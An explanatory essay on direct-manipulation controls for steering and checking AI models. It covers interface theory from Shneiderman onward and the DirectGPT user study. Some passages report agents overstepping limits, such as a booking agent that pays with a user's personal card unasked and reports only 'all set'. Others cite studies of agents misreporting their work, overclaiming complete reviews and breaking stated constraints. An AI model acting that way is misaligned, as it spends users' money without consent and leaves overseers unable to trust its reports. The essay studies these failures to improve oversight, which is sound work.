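# Direct-manipulation controls for steering and checking AI models

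## Direct manipulation, distance and reified commands

Direct manipulation is a style of computer interface in which people act on objects they can see, in quick steps they can undo. Examples include dragging a file into a folder and pulling the corner of a photograph to enlarge it. Older systems required people to type instructions in a command language, but graphical interfaces became standard in everyday computing from the 1980s on. With large language models, people type instructions again, now in ordinary prose, and the model returns text, a picture, a program or a completed task. Since 2023, researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by turning parts of a prompt into buttons, sliders, checklists and other objects that a person can see, adjust and reuse. Do these controls help people tell a model what they want more accurately, and do they help people find and correct errors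 in its output?

Both halves of that question depend on the difference between a stated goal and an intended one. The stated goal is what the person has told the system through words or controls. The intended goal is what the person wants, including unstated conditions and preferences that form only after seeing a result. Someone who asks a model for a one-page summary of a contract for her manager has stated a length, a document and a reader. She may also assume that the summary will mention the penalty clause, and she may find on reading it that she would rather have the dates in a table. Steering is changing what the model produces or does, before it starts or while it works. Oversight is judging the result against a standard, and correcting or rejecting it if it fails. A length slider helps her steer, but it doesn't help her notice that the penalty clause is missing.

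### Shneiderman's principles

In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman began by observing that most users of interactive systems at the time tolerated or disliked them. A few systems, however, had enthusiastic users who enjoyed the work, felt competent at it and were eager to show the system to newcomers. Shneiderman talked with these users, examined the systems they used and looked for common features.

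His strongest example was text editing. A line editor showed one line of a document at a time, and people moved around with commands such as UP 6. A display editor showed 24 to 66 lines at once, with a cursor that followed the arrow keys, and a deleted word vanished immediately. Teresa Roberts had found in a 1980 dissertation that people using display editors needed about half as much time overall. He had little such evidence for his other examples. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, let people change one number in a large table and see every figure that depended on it change too. Newcomers could play the video game Pong passably after watching someone else for thirty seconds. Players of such games needed no error messages, because they could see when a spaceship was too far to the left and how to correct it. His favourite example was driving a car. The driver sees the road, turns the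 wheel left to go left and corrects the turn as the view changes, which is easier than typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then another command to find out where the car is.

From these cases he drew four principles:

- The object of interest stays in view the whole time.
- People work by physical actions, such as moving and selecting with a mouse, or by pressing labelled buttons, and need no complex syntax.
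- Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object shows at once.
- People can begin with very little knowledge and learn the rest in layers.

Shneiderman explained why this works in terms of memory. Users need to know what they want done, such as moving a sentence to another paragraph, and that knowledge carries over from one program to the next. They also need to know the syntax, which is arbitrary and which they forget quickly unless they use it often. Shneiderman, who worked with half a dozen text editors in a week, complained that K meant "keep this file" in one and "kill this file" in another. When the objects are in view and users act on them with a few physical actions, they have much less syntax to remember.

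This is fairly thin evidence for the principles. Shneiderman chose the systems because people loved them, so he could not tell how many unloved systems had the same features. But he was frank about the drawbacks. In one series of studies, programmers who had a detailed flowchart understood, debugged and modified a program no better than those who had only the code. In another, it made no difference whether people had a diagram or text, but those given a description of the program's data did consistently better than those given a description of the order of its steps. What a display contains seems to matter more than whether it is a picture. He added that an icon can take as long to learn as a word, that users may grasp a visual analogy quickly but draw wrong conclusions about what the system permits, and that experienced users would rather see fifty document names on the screen than ten icons.

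### Two gulfs and two kinds of distance

Shneiderman had a list of features, and Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, wanted to know why those features should make any difference. They were cognitive scientists in San Diego, and they took as their starting point the feeling of directness that users reported. Their proposal was that an interface feels direct when it takes little mental effort to use, and that the effort goes into crossing two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the actions the interface lets her express. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system shows and what she needs to know to judge whether she has reached her goal. (Writers on AI have since proposed a third.)

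Each gulf has a part that concerns meaning and a part that concerns physical form. Semantic distance is the gap between what an interface can express and what the person has in mind. On the input side, Hutchins and colleagues asked whether a person can say what they mean in the interface's language, and whether they can say it concisely. On the output side, semantic distance is the work a person must still do after reading the display to know whether things went well. Hutchins and colleagues gave the example of an operator who wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank. The operator can work out the rate from a gauge of the current level, but only by watching it and remembering earlier readings. A gauge that displays the rate saves that work.

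Articulatory distance is how far the form of an input or output lies from its meaning. Moving a mouse left to move a cursor left involves a shorter distance than typing a command to do the same thing, because the hand's movement resembles the cursor's, while the letters of a word don't resemble what the word means. For outputs, a moving graph and a table of numbers may contain the same information about a changing quantity, but the graph has the shorter articulatory distance because its line goes up when the quantity does. *Computation via Direct Manipulation* (Norman and Hutchins, 1988) later renamed this "referential distance", but the older name is still the usual one.

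A person crosses these distances in order. She forms an intention that the interface can express, chooses the movements or keystrokes that express it, and carries them out. Then she looks at the display, interprets it, and compares what it means with what she wanted.

Deleting files shows how much the distances can differ within one task. Suppose a person wants to delete the old drafts of a report from a folder of forty files. On a Unix system, she can type `rm draft*`, which removes every file whose name begins with "draft". On a graphical desktop, she can select the icons and drag them to a picture of a trash can.

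She is thinking of "the old drafts of the report", but she can't express exactly that in either interface. In the command language, she can use file names and patterns of letters. If she has named her drafts consistently, the pattern is about as short as the thought. If she hasn't, she must look up each name and type it. On the desktop, she picks out the icons and has to decide about every file. So the semantic distance on the input side depends as much on how she names files as on the style of the interface. The articulatory distance is greater in the command language, because the letters "rm" don't resemble removal and an asterisk stands for "anything after this" only by convention, whereas dragging a file to the trash resembles getting rid of it. Slips in an arbitrary form can also do serious damage. With a stray space before the asterisk, the same command removes every ordinary file in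 the folder. Norman and Hutchins point out that nobody can try to delete a nonexistent file on the Macintosh, because there is no icon to drag. They came to think that this was a large part of the appeal of direct manipulation, and that direct manipulation works best where the objects on the screen can't be combined in a meaningless way.

After a successful deletion, Unix normally prints nothing, so she has to ask for a new listing and check that the names are gone. On the desktop she sees the icons leave the folder, which reduces articulatory distance. But she needs to know whether she deleted the right files, meaning whether those drafts were really out of date and whether one of them held the only copy of a good paragraph. Icons and listings both show a name and perhaps a date, so dragging brings her no closer to the answer than typing. The desktop's advantage here is that she can usually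 take a file back out of the trash, whereas a file deleted with `rm` ordinarily can't be recovered.

Practice can hide distance. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who only had to think of deleting a word and his fingers typed "dw". Nothing could have seemed more direct to him, but that was because of his practice, not the interface, and a newcomer still faces the gap he had learned to cross. Distance also depends on the task. A piano is more direct than a violin for playing a middle C, because it has one key for that note, but the violin is more direct for playing a melody with expressive changes of pitch, because the player's fingers are on the string. A designer who calls a slider or a button direct should therefore specify the task.

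### Direct engagement

A good command language can also have short distances, so Hutchins and colleagues held that direct manipulation requires direct engagement as well, the sense of acting on the things themselves. They contrasted two ways of thinking about an interface. In a conversation, the person describes what she wants to an intermediary, which acts on a world she cannot touch. In a model world, she performs the actions herself and sees the objects change. Chatting with a language model is a nearly pure case of conversation. The choice between the two came up again in a well-known 1997 debate about software agents.

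The technical condition for engagement is that the person can use the system's output as part of their next input. File listings of the 1980s failed this condition because they printed names, and acting on a printed name did nothing to the file. On the desktop, the person drags the same icon that shows the file. Hutchins and colleagues insisted that pictures are not required and that words will do if they behave as objects. This matters for language models, whose output is mostly words. A draft meets the condition if a person can select a sentence and act on it, but not if she has to describe the sentence as "the one near the end about delivery dates".

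They also asked for an unobtrusive interface and for no delay between action and result, except where the delay belongs to the subject matter. A model that takes twenty seconds to rewrite a page breaks the requirement on delay, and Shneiderman's third principle, however well designed its controls are. They admitted that they knew little about what produces the feeling of engagement, and they gave their conditions as a minimum.

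### What direct manipulation gives up

Hutchins and colleagues ended with a list of direct manipulation's drawbacks, most of which are easy to see in the file example. If the person clears out her old drafts every Friday, she does better to write the instruction once, as a script, than to repeat the dragging. A script can also contain a variable, a name that stands for whichever folder she chooses next time, whereas an icon stands for only one folder. A description such as "every draft more than a year old, in any folder" is easy to write but very hard to express by dragging, because an icon depicts a single file and there is no obvious picture of a whole class of files. Dragging is also less precise than typing, because a movement is only as accurate as the hand that makes it. Someone who wants a label exactly three millimetres from the edge of a page will prefer to type the number.

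Language handles repetition, variables, classes and exact quantities well. The authors wrote that giving up conversation also means giving up descriptions, which are powerful. They thought the right balance depended on the task and knew of no way to measure the tradeoffs.

Norman and Hutchins report an experiment by Miriam Schustack that tested some of this. People copied a series of pictures with one of two drawing programs that could do almost the same things. One group used a mouse and saw each change as they made it, while the other typed a script in a symbolic language and saw the picture only when they ran it. The first picture, a circle in the middle of the page, took the mouse group about five minutes and the script group about half an hour, though the script group needed only ten minutes for the second picture. The mouse was clearly faster over the whole series, but the scripts gave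 more accurate copies on every aspect of quality where the raters found a difference. Both groups did well, with an overall average above 4.5 out of 5, and Norman and Hutchins don't give the number of participants, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They explain that a small correction with the mouse could easily spoil what was already there, so people stopped when the picture was good enough. Fine adjustments were simple with the script, so people continued until they were satisfied. An interface that gives decent results quickly may therefore also tempt people to settle for them.

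Another limit is that the theory of the two gulfs starts with a person who already has an intention, which the interface helps her express. Hutchins and colleagues said that direct manipulation does not help someone who cannot form the intention because she does not know the subject. A person who has no idea what a good contract summary contains will not learn it from a slider. Hutchins and colleagues also saw that people can cross a gulf by changing how they think. After enough use, they come to think about the task in the interface's terms, and some intentions may then never arise. A set of controls could therefore bring a user's stated and intended goals together by teaching her to want what the controls offer.

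### Commands that become objects

By 2000 nearly every personal computer had windows, icons and menus, but Beaudouin-Lafon (2000), in *Instrumental Interaction*, thought that such interfaces had not kept Shneiderman's principles. To change something in a typical program, a person selected it, chose a command from a menu, filled in a dialog box and clicked OK, and only then saw the result. This is the same sequence as typing a command, a file name and some settings, then pressing return. He proposed giving people visible instruments for acting on their documents. A familiar example is the scrollbar, which is both an object that people can take hold of and the command "scroll".

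The general name for this step is reification, which Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay (2000) define in *Reification, Polymorphism and Reuse* as the process that turns concepts into objects. They developed the idea while redesigning an editor for Petri nets, which are diagrams of circles, boxes and arrows that engineers use to model systems in which many things happen at once. Users of the old editor spent a lot of time on layout, mainly using a set of "align" commands. These commands moved the selected shapes into line, but the program kept no record that the shapes belonged together. Anyone who later wanted to move one of them had to find and select all the others by hand, and Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay watched users do this repeatedly.

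In the new editor, the alignment command became a guideline, a dashed line on the diagram. Shapes snap to the guideline when they come near it, move with it when the user moves it, and come free when she pulls them away. A shape can be attached to a horizontal and a vertical guideline at the same time. Unlike the old command, which acted once and left nothing behind, the guideline stays on the page, where people can see the alignment, change it, add to it or remove it.

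Turning commands into objects risks multiplying the kinds of object, each needing its own commands. Polymorphism limits this by letting one command apply to objects of different types. "Delete" works on a word, a drawing or a spreadsheet cell. In the Petri net editor, applying a colour to a guideline applies it to every shape on the line. The remaining principle, reuse, lets people use earlier input again, as when they redo a complicated command without retyping it, or earlier output, as when they copy a finished drawing and alter the copy. A spreadsheet macro draws on all three principles. The user performs a series of steps once while the program records them, and can then apply them to other cells as a single new command.

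Some of the drawbacks described in 1985 seem smaller when commands are turned into objects. A macro can handle repetition. A paragraph style in a word processor is a visible object that represents a whole class of paragraphs, and a group in a drawing program represents a set of shapes in the same way. But someone has to assign the members to the class first. If nobody has done so, the user still has to describe the set, as with "every draft more than a year old".

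The evidence that the guideline was an improvement came mostly later. In 2000 there were only preliminary tests, in which everyone could use the new tools after ten minutes of practice. In *Beyond Snapping* (2016), Ciolfi Felice, Maudet and colleagues, again including Beaudouin-Lafon and Mackay, built a more developed version called StickyLines and compared it with standard commands for aligning and spacing objects. Each participant used both, on simple and complex layouts. On the complex ones, StickyLines was 40% faster and took 49% fewer actions. The tool's designers ran the test themselves, but differences that large are hard to dismiss. However, alignment is an unusually favorable test case because anyone can see when shapes are in line, which leaves hardly any gulf of evaluation.

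Part of a prompt can also be turned into an object, called a reified control. For example, "Make it more formal" can become a slider that runs from casual to formal and stays beside the text. The slider is less predictable than a guideline in a drawing program, which computes exactly where a shape must go. A language model has to interpret what "more formal" means, so however the slider is designed, the person cannot know beforehand which words will change.

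Faraji, Tavakoli and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development*, applied all of this older theory to prompts. They described writing a prompt as involving large semantic and articulatory distance and only indirect engagement, and built two alternatives to chat for people who plan courses. Both kept the course outline visible as a table that users could edit by hand. In one, users clicked buttons for predefined operations. In the other, they wrote commands in their own words, saved them, and dragged topics from the outline onto a saved command to run it again. Twenty educators used each version and an ordinary chat window for twenty minutes each, in random order.

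The buttons scored much better than chat or the saved commands. They were rated 86.75 out of 100 for usability, against 69.00 for chat, and 2.25 for workload on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.30 for chat. The saved commands scored 70.75 and 3.00, neither significantly different from chat. These results fit the 1985 trade-off fairly well. The buttons had short distances because experts had tailored them to one task, but they could do little else. The saved commands were more general, but the teachers had to find the words themselves. All these figures are the teachers' own ratings of effort and ease. Each teacher had also written a course outline by hand before starting, but Faraji and colleagues report no comparison between those outlines and the ones produced with the three interfaces.

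## Alignment described as a problem of interface design

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to produce what people intend without undesirable side effects, and developers pursue it mainly through training. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) treats alignment as something users also do each time they use a system. People using ordinary software pick an operation, such as deleting a word, while people using a generative model describe an outcome and leave the model to work out the operations. Terry and colleagues, most of them at Google, ask what an interface has to provide for this second way of working.

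### Specification, process and evaluation

The running example is a person who asks a coding assistant to write a TODO app. Specification alignment is agreement on what to produce. The request leaves out the programming language and the features, so the assistant might reply that it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete tasks. The person can correct this before the assistant writes any code. Process alignment is agreement on how to produce the app, such as which libraries to use. Evaluation alignment means helping the person assess the result. It includes verification (checking whether the app meets the person's requirements) and comprehension (understanding the code), which is harder.

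The model can start work before the person has confirmed its interpretation of the request. If a wrong guess would do little harm, it is often quicker to let the model produce something and then fix it. Terry and colleagues make an exception for actions that are costly, unsafe or impossible to undo, before which the person should be able to check the model's interpretation.

Each kind of alignment has a corresponding gulf. The Specification Gulf covers part of the old gulf of execution, and the Validation Gulf roughly replaces the gulf of evaluation. The Process Gulf is new and overlaps with both of the old gulfs.

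The idea of a separate Process Gulf adds little for a drawing program, because the user settles the method herself by choosing every operation. If she asks a model for a picture of a harbour at dusk, she settles only the subject. Many image generators turn random noise into a picture in small steps, a process no painter uses, and they work on numbers that a painter couldn't interpret. She may want to change how the model makes the picture, which is a problem of execution. She may also need to know how the model made it before she can judge the result, which is a problem of evaluation. That need is greater with a spreadsheet than with a picture, because a total can look reasonable even when the model has left out half the rows.

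Some controls over the process give people little idea of what they are controlling. The image generator Midjourney has a "chaos" setting that controls how varied its pictures are, but Terry and colleagues point out that the interface doesn't show what a particular value will do. When the real process is too foreign to control, they suggest a "surrogate process", a simpler stand-in that people can edit. Their example is a spreadsheet system by Michael Xieyang Liu and colleagues. A model turns a request into code, a fixed procedure translates the code into plain-language steps, and the person edits the steps and sends them back to get new code. People in Liu's study found the steps useful for understanding and debugging.

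Showing an agent's steps doesn't always explain its choices or calculations. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants liked having an agent's work broken into steps and found it easier to check. But one noted that the agent did not explain why it had picked one of several options, and four could not see the calculations behind the values.

The three-gulf model sorts problems into types, and Terry and colleagues support it by describing existing products in its terms, not by experiment. The distinction between "what" and "how" is also unclear, because a person who insists on a particular library has made the method part of what she wants. Terry and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to close any of the three gulfs completely for sufficiently advanced systems. They also say that designers shouldn't seek agreement on everything, since that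 would make the tools tedious to use.

### The gulf of envisioning

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) places the difficulty earlier, before the person has anything definite to specify. Designers of ordinary software could mostly take a person's intention for granted because they had studied the task and provided a command for each thing people were likely to want. A blank prompt box offers no such commands, so people who cannot form an intention, a case Hutchins and colleagues had set aside, are no longer unusual.

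Suppose someone asks a model to write a toast for Taylor. She will probably get a better one if she asks for five heartwarming minutes for her best friend's retirement party, with a joke and good wishes for the golf course. To write that prompt, though, she has to imagine the toast. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the difficulty into three gaps:

- The capability gap is not knowing how to frame the task so that the model can do it. Cutting two pages to one, for instance, involves many decisions about what to keep, which writers usually make as they go along.
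- The instruction gap is not knowing which words will get the desired result, when a small change of wording can alter the output a great deal.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the output, and so having nothing to compare it with.

The intentionality gap needs a different remedy from the gulf of evaluation, though the two can look alike. A clearer display helps people who can't tell what the system has done, but not someone who can read a toast the model wrote and still has no idea whether a better one was possible. Subramonyam and colleagues expect such people to rely too heavily on the model, or to settle on its first attempt and only polish it. They recommend specialised tools that prompt users for missing details, such as who the audience is.

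Their argument rests on older research into writing and problem-solving and on an analysis of three existing interfaces. It is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often people get stuck this way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gulf as a current problem that calls for better models as well as better interfaces.

### SPEAR and the flight booking

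Terry and colleagues analyze single requests. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) focuses more on agents, meaning models that plan, use tools and act on someone's behalf, often for the same person over months. It keeps specification, process and evaluation and adds adaptation and recalibration, and the initials of the five terms form its name. Adaptation is how the agent changes to suit the person, including what it should carry over from earlier tasks and what it should drop. Recalibration is how the person changes her trust, expectations and habits as she learns what the agent can do.

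In the main example, a researcher asks an agent to book her flight to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight and tries to pay from the company account, which has expired. It then finds her personal card saved on the booking page, uses it without asking, and reports only, "Your flight is booked. All set."

The flight is right, so if she checks only the itinerary, she will find nothing wrong until her card statement arrives. Long and Chilton call this a failure of process, because the agent treated permission to book as permission to choose how to pay. It could also count as a failure of specification, since she presumably didn't want to spend her own money, but she could hardly have said so beforehand because the question came up only when the company account failed. Sliders for price and departure time would not have covered it, and she needed the agent to stop and ask when the account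 failed.

The agent's message was also inadequate. Long and Chilton's improved version includes the $350 price and a warning that the flight lands 30 minutes after her deadline. It also has buttons for finding an earlier flight and viewing the cancellation terms. This version is much more useful, but it still doesn't mention the card. Somebody has to guess which facts the person will want to check, and payment is easy to forget when it usually goes through.

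The two added parts of SPEAR concern later trips. Suppose the researcher had agreed to use her own card once and claim the money back. If the agent proposes the same card next time and she accepts because it is convenient, the exception becomes a routine, and she is soon paying for every conference up front and waiting to be reimbursed. Long and Chilton would have the agent ask whether to switch back once the company account works again. After several good bookings, she may also read only the summary, or tell the agent to book anything under $400 without asking. Long and Chilton count this as better alignment only if her trust matches what the agent can reliably do. Either habit would make a switched card harder to notice. *SPEAR* is a short position paper with no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the messages it recommends would prevent such problems.

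### What training covers and what it leaves out

Long and Chilton argue that aligning a model before release, by collecting people's judgements of its answers and training it towards the preferred ones, is necessary but increasingly insufficient. They say people often don't know what they want until they see what the system produces. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) also object to static records of preferences, arguing that preferences emerge through interaction.

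The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, tells the model to attend to a person's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", and to the final goals behind them. The model should also respect "background desiderata", standards a person might never think to mention, such as not switching to a different programming language, and ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. So Anthropic is already training for the intended goal and for some of the conduct that Long and Chilton want from an interface. A model that had fully learned to do this would probably have asked about the card even in a plain chat window.

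Training can cover unstated conditions that most people share and situations that no designer foresaw. It also protects people who never open a settings panel, and third parties whom a user might want to harm. But it can't supply facts about one particular user, such as whether her employer reimburses her, and it doesn't let her see or reverse what the model did. An interface can do both if its designer has put the relevant fact on the screen and somebody looks at it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes the related argument that a model's weights don't capture how people repair misunderstandings or who is accountable for the outcome. Askell and Carlsmith, who did most of the writing on Anthropic's document, admit that training is "still far from perfect" and give this as a reason to keep people able to correct the model.

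Records of real use give some idea of how much trouble better specification could prevent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions with coding agents for moments when a programmer objected or corrected something, and found 16,118. In 26.95% of these episodes the agent had misread what the programmer wanted, and in 44.10% of those misreadings the request had left an important gap. Better ways of specifying might well have helped there. But the commonest problem, at 38.33%, was that the agent broke a constraint the programmer had stated. A slider or checkbox could make such a constraint easier to set or harder to lose in a long conversation, but these programmers had already managed to express it. Inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work appeared in 22.58% of episodes. (An episode can belong to more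 than one category.)

Problems per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more readily than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. Their count includes only problems that programmers noticed and mentioned, so it omits false reports that programmers believed.

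### When the model's report is wrong

Terry and colleagues largely set aside deceptive AI and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. That is reasonable for a paper about everyday interaction. But an agent's report on its work can be false without any intent to deceive, and people often have little else to go on when they evaluate that work.

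*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by comparing their reviews of file collections with logs of what they had read. Each agent had instructions to report how it had scoped its review, roughly what the designer of a good evaluation panel would request. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed a complete review anyway, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap.

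Agents that made these false claims missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but their users would have known to keep looking. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to every task. Training has not removed the problem. OpenAI had rewarded an earlier model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but its later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

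Coding agents often make false or unsupported claims about ordinary work too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one such claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of cases, they found such claims alongside real work. One agent pushed a real fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the health check it relied on was for the previous version.

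A better interface helps with this only if its information comes from somewhere other than the agent's own report. Suppose the booking agent charged the researcher's personal card but entered "company account" in a panel headed "Payment". The panel would be easy to read but wrong, and she would have less reason to check than if it were blank. A panel filled in from the airline's receipt would show her personal card regardless of what the agent wrote.

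Terry and colleagues' suggestions for evaluating code differ in the same way. Comments and plain-language explanations are usually the model's account of its work, and can be wrong just as its report can. Running the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, produces evidence that doesn't depend on that account, but only for the conditions tested. The steps in Liu's spreadsheet system are also fairly trustworthy, because a fixed procedure derives them from the code.

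Access to the records may not be enough to catch false claims in a report. Yang and colleagues built a detector from a language model and a list of the ways reports go wrong, and it caught 86.98% of the false claims. The same model caught only 59.71% when they gave it the same records and just asked it to find unfaithful claims. These results are for a model, but a person reading a long log could plausibly need similar guidance.

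In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should not decide whether its own task is complete. Across seven models, the share of tasks that agents claimed to have finished exceeded the share that passed the official tests by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. In the proposed system, a firm requirement counts as met only when a check outside the agent confirms it. Such a check can confirm "under $400" but not "convenient", so the system leaves subjective requirements as guidance for the agent. The person still has to judge those herself, and she may not have decided what she means by "convenient".

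The case for treating interface design as a means of alignment rests on two claims that need separate evidence. A price slider, for example, could help a user find a cheaper flight without making her any more aware of whose card was charged for it. The first claim is that controls help people specify what they want. If so, people who use them should get results closer to their goals, and not merely find the tool easier to use. The second is that controls help people find a model's errors. To test that, researchers have to give people flawed work and count how many of the flaws they catch and how often they reject something that was right.

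## DirectGPT: pointing at a model's output instead of describing it

In *DirectGPT*, Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether controls help people specify what they want. They objected that chat makes people describe things they could point at. Someone who wants a synonym for one word in a long passage must tell the model which word she means, where it is, what to do with it and to leave everything else alone. In DirectGPT, she clicks on the word and types "synonym". Richard Bolt's Put-That-There (1980) had already let people move shapes around a display by speaking and pointing, but it accepted only a small set of commands. A language model accepts almost any command, so the same design could work for text, code and drawings.

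### How DirectGPT works

DirectGPT keeps the current version of the text, code or drawing in one place on the screen. It replaces that version with each new result and highlights the changes, whereas a chat window adds each version to the bottom of the conversation. The drawings are in SVG, a text format that describes each shape's position, size and colour, but DirectGPT shows only the picture.

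People can still type a prompt that applies to everything, as in chat. If they select one or more parts first, the prompt applies only to those. They can also drag a part into the prompt and use it as a word. To give a flower a stem, a person types "draw a black line from here to there", drops the bottom petal onto "here" and drops a point near the bottom of the picture onto "there". A thumbnail of the petal replaces "here", and the point's coordinates replace "there".

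Once a prompt has run, DirectGPT turns it into a button in a toolbar. The button for the stem reads "draw a black line from ? to ?", and after pressing it, the person can draw another line with two clicks. DirectGPT can make these buttons automatically because the person's gestures have already separated the objects from the action. It also has an ordinary undo command, which treats a change to five selected words as one step.

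### From the gesture to the prompt

DirectGPT turns every gesture into text before sending it to the model. Suppose someone revising *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* selects "a White Rabbit" and types "add description of its tail". DirectGPT sends the model the whole paragraph with a placeholder where the selected words were. Below the paragraph, it adds the selected words, the person's instruction, and a request to rewrite the placeholder accordingly. The model returns only the new phrase, "a White Rabbit with a fluffy, cotton-like tail", and DirectGPT inserts it into the paragraph, so the rest of the paragraph can't change.

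This protection can leave awkward sentences. The next words in Carroll's sentence are "with pink eyes", so it now describes a rabbit "with a fluffy, cotton-like tail with pink eyes". A human editor would probably rearrange the whole description, but the model can't change anything outside the selection.

Dragging doesn't protect the rest of the output in this way. If someone drags two words into a prompt to make it read "replace [hot] and [suddenly] with synonyms", DirectGPT puts numbered marks around both words in the paragraph, refers to them by number and adds the instruction "Keep rest of the text identical". The model then rewrites the whole paragraph. For drawings, DirectGPT gives every shape an identifier, names the relevant ones in the prompt and asks the model for the modified picture's code. Dragging therefore identifies exactly which object the person means, but only an instruction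 protects the rest of the text, and the published example of a drawing prompt lacks even that. Selecting and dragging probably feel to the person like two ways of doing the same thing.

Selecting and dragging shorten both distances on the input side. Semantic distance shrinks because the user can now express "this one" directly, which may take a sentence in chat. Articulatory distance shrinks because pointing at a petal, unlike typing "lower left", resembles what the user means. The toolbar mostly shortens semantic distance, since a single command replaces a sentence describing the operation, although its buttons are still labeled with words. On the output side, the fixed position and the highlighting let the user see what changed without comparing two versions, but don't help her decide whether the new description is any good.

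Undo makes a wrong guess easy to reverse, though it shortens neither distance. DirectGPT also meets Hutchins and colleagues' main condition for direct engagement, because people can use the model's output as part of their next input.

While the model is working, DirectGPT shows a pulsing effect on the objects that the person selected or dragged into the prompt. This feedback can mislead when the prompt is "turn all circles blue except [this]", because the pulsing circle is the one that should stay as it is.

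### The comparison with ChatGPT

Masson and colleagues recruited twelve people aged 20 to 34 from their own institution. All of them had programming experience and had used ChatGPT before. Each used both DirectGPT and a replica of ChatGPT in a one-hour remote session, and the order varied between participants. Both tools ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. The replica also displayed drawings as pictures, so nobody had to read SVG code.

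With each interface, participants edited a literary passage of about 250 words, a short JavaScript function and a simple drawing of a flower or a smiley face. There were four tasks for each kind of material, which made 288 trials in all. Three called for local changes, such as replacing five words with synonyms, renaming a variable or removing three shapes. The fourth changed the whole passage, function or drawing, for instance by putting the passage into the future tense, translating the function into Python or turning the picture upside down. Participants had three minutes per task. The researchers chose tasks that the model could do if prompted correctly.

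Participants could see what they had to achieve throughout. For drawings, the screen showed the finished picture beside the word "Reproduce". For local text edits, it showed the passage with the relevant words in yellow and a note such as "Text in yellow => synonyms". Supplying the goals made the comparison cleaner, but it meant that participants didn't have to decide which words to replace or discover halfway through that they wanted something else. The study therefore tests how well people can convey a goal they already have. Its conditions also suit pointing, since a yellow highlight is easy to copy as a selection but awkward to describe in words.

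Participants took an average of 56 seconds per task with DirectGPT, compared with 1 minute 57 seconds with chat. Most of the difference remained after subtracting the time spent waiting for the model. With DirectGPT, they also used about half as many prompts (1.90 compared with 3.67), and their prompts were 72% shorter. The true difference in time may be larger, because participants hit the three-minute limit in 35% of trials with chat and 8% with DirectGPT.

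The evidence on success is weaker because it relies on participants' own ratings. After each task, they rated how close they had come to the target on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.84 for DirectGPT and 3.89 for chat. Masson and colleagues also write that people were "25% more successful", which appears to be the ratio of these two averages. They report no independent score for the edited texts, programs and pictures, and no count of unwanted changes. Participants could compare a picture with the target, but for text they had to judge whether the rest of the passage was still intact, and some said they couldn't do this with chat. One called checking "basically impossible", and another reported reading too slowly to be sure. Low ratings for chat may partly reflect this doubt. Localized edits in DirectGPT left the rest of the passage unchanged, so participants didn't need to check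 it.

The results for code suggest that pointing helps more when the parts of an output are hard to name. Participants were still somewhat faster with DirectGPT, but they rated their results almost the same with both interfaces, and the difference of 0.10 could easily be chance. Code already has names and a clear order, so people could write "the first inner for loop". Prose and pictures have fewer convenient names for their parts. When using chat, two participants asked the model to label the shapes in a drawing and then used those labels, and two others found similar ways to establish names. They didn't need to do this with DirectGPT because they could point.

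Participants localized 68% of their DirectGPT prompts by selecting something first. They dragged objects into 14% and used the toolbar for 20%. For the global tasks, everyone just typed. Eight of the twelve wrote politely to chat, as if to a person ("Awesome. You forgot the hands though"), but none did so with DirectGPT. One explained that DirectGPT felt "more like a tool". Participants rated DirectGPT 92 out of 100 for usability and chat 53, and all twelve preferred DirectGPT.

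It is hard to tell which feature was responsible for the results, because the study compared all of DirectGPT's features together with chat. Nine participants named localized prompts as the most useful feature, but a localized prompt in DirectGPT both lets the user point at text and prevents the model from changing anything else. Testing a version that gave the model the selected text only as a hint would have separated the two effects.

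The results also depend on the age of the model. When participants asked chat to "remove the nose" from the smiley face, gpt-3.5-turbo often removed the eyes as well, and a current model would probably make that mistake less often. Masson and colleagues answer that people still preferred combining gestures with language in a 1989 experiment where a hidden human carried out the commands. That supports the preference, but it doesn't show how much faster or more accurate pointing would be than chat with a better model.

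### What the model still decides

Pointing identifies the object a person means, but the model still has to interpret what to do to it. For example, "add description of its tail" doesn't specify the description's length or tone, or what the tail looks like. *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* (2025) treats it as sensible to use text for the broad goal and gestures for precise references and constraints. A control with a defined effect, such as the map settings tested in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), leaves much less to interpret.

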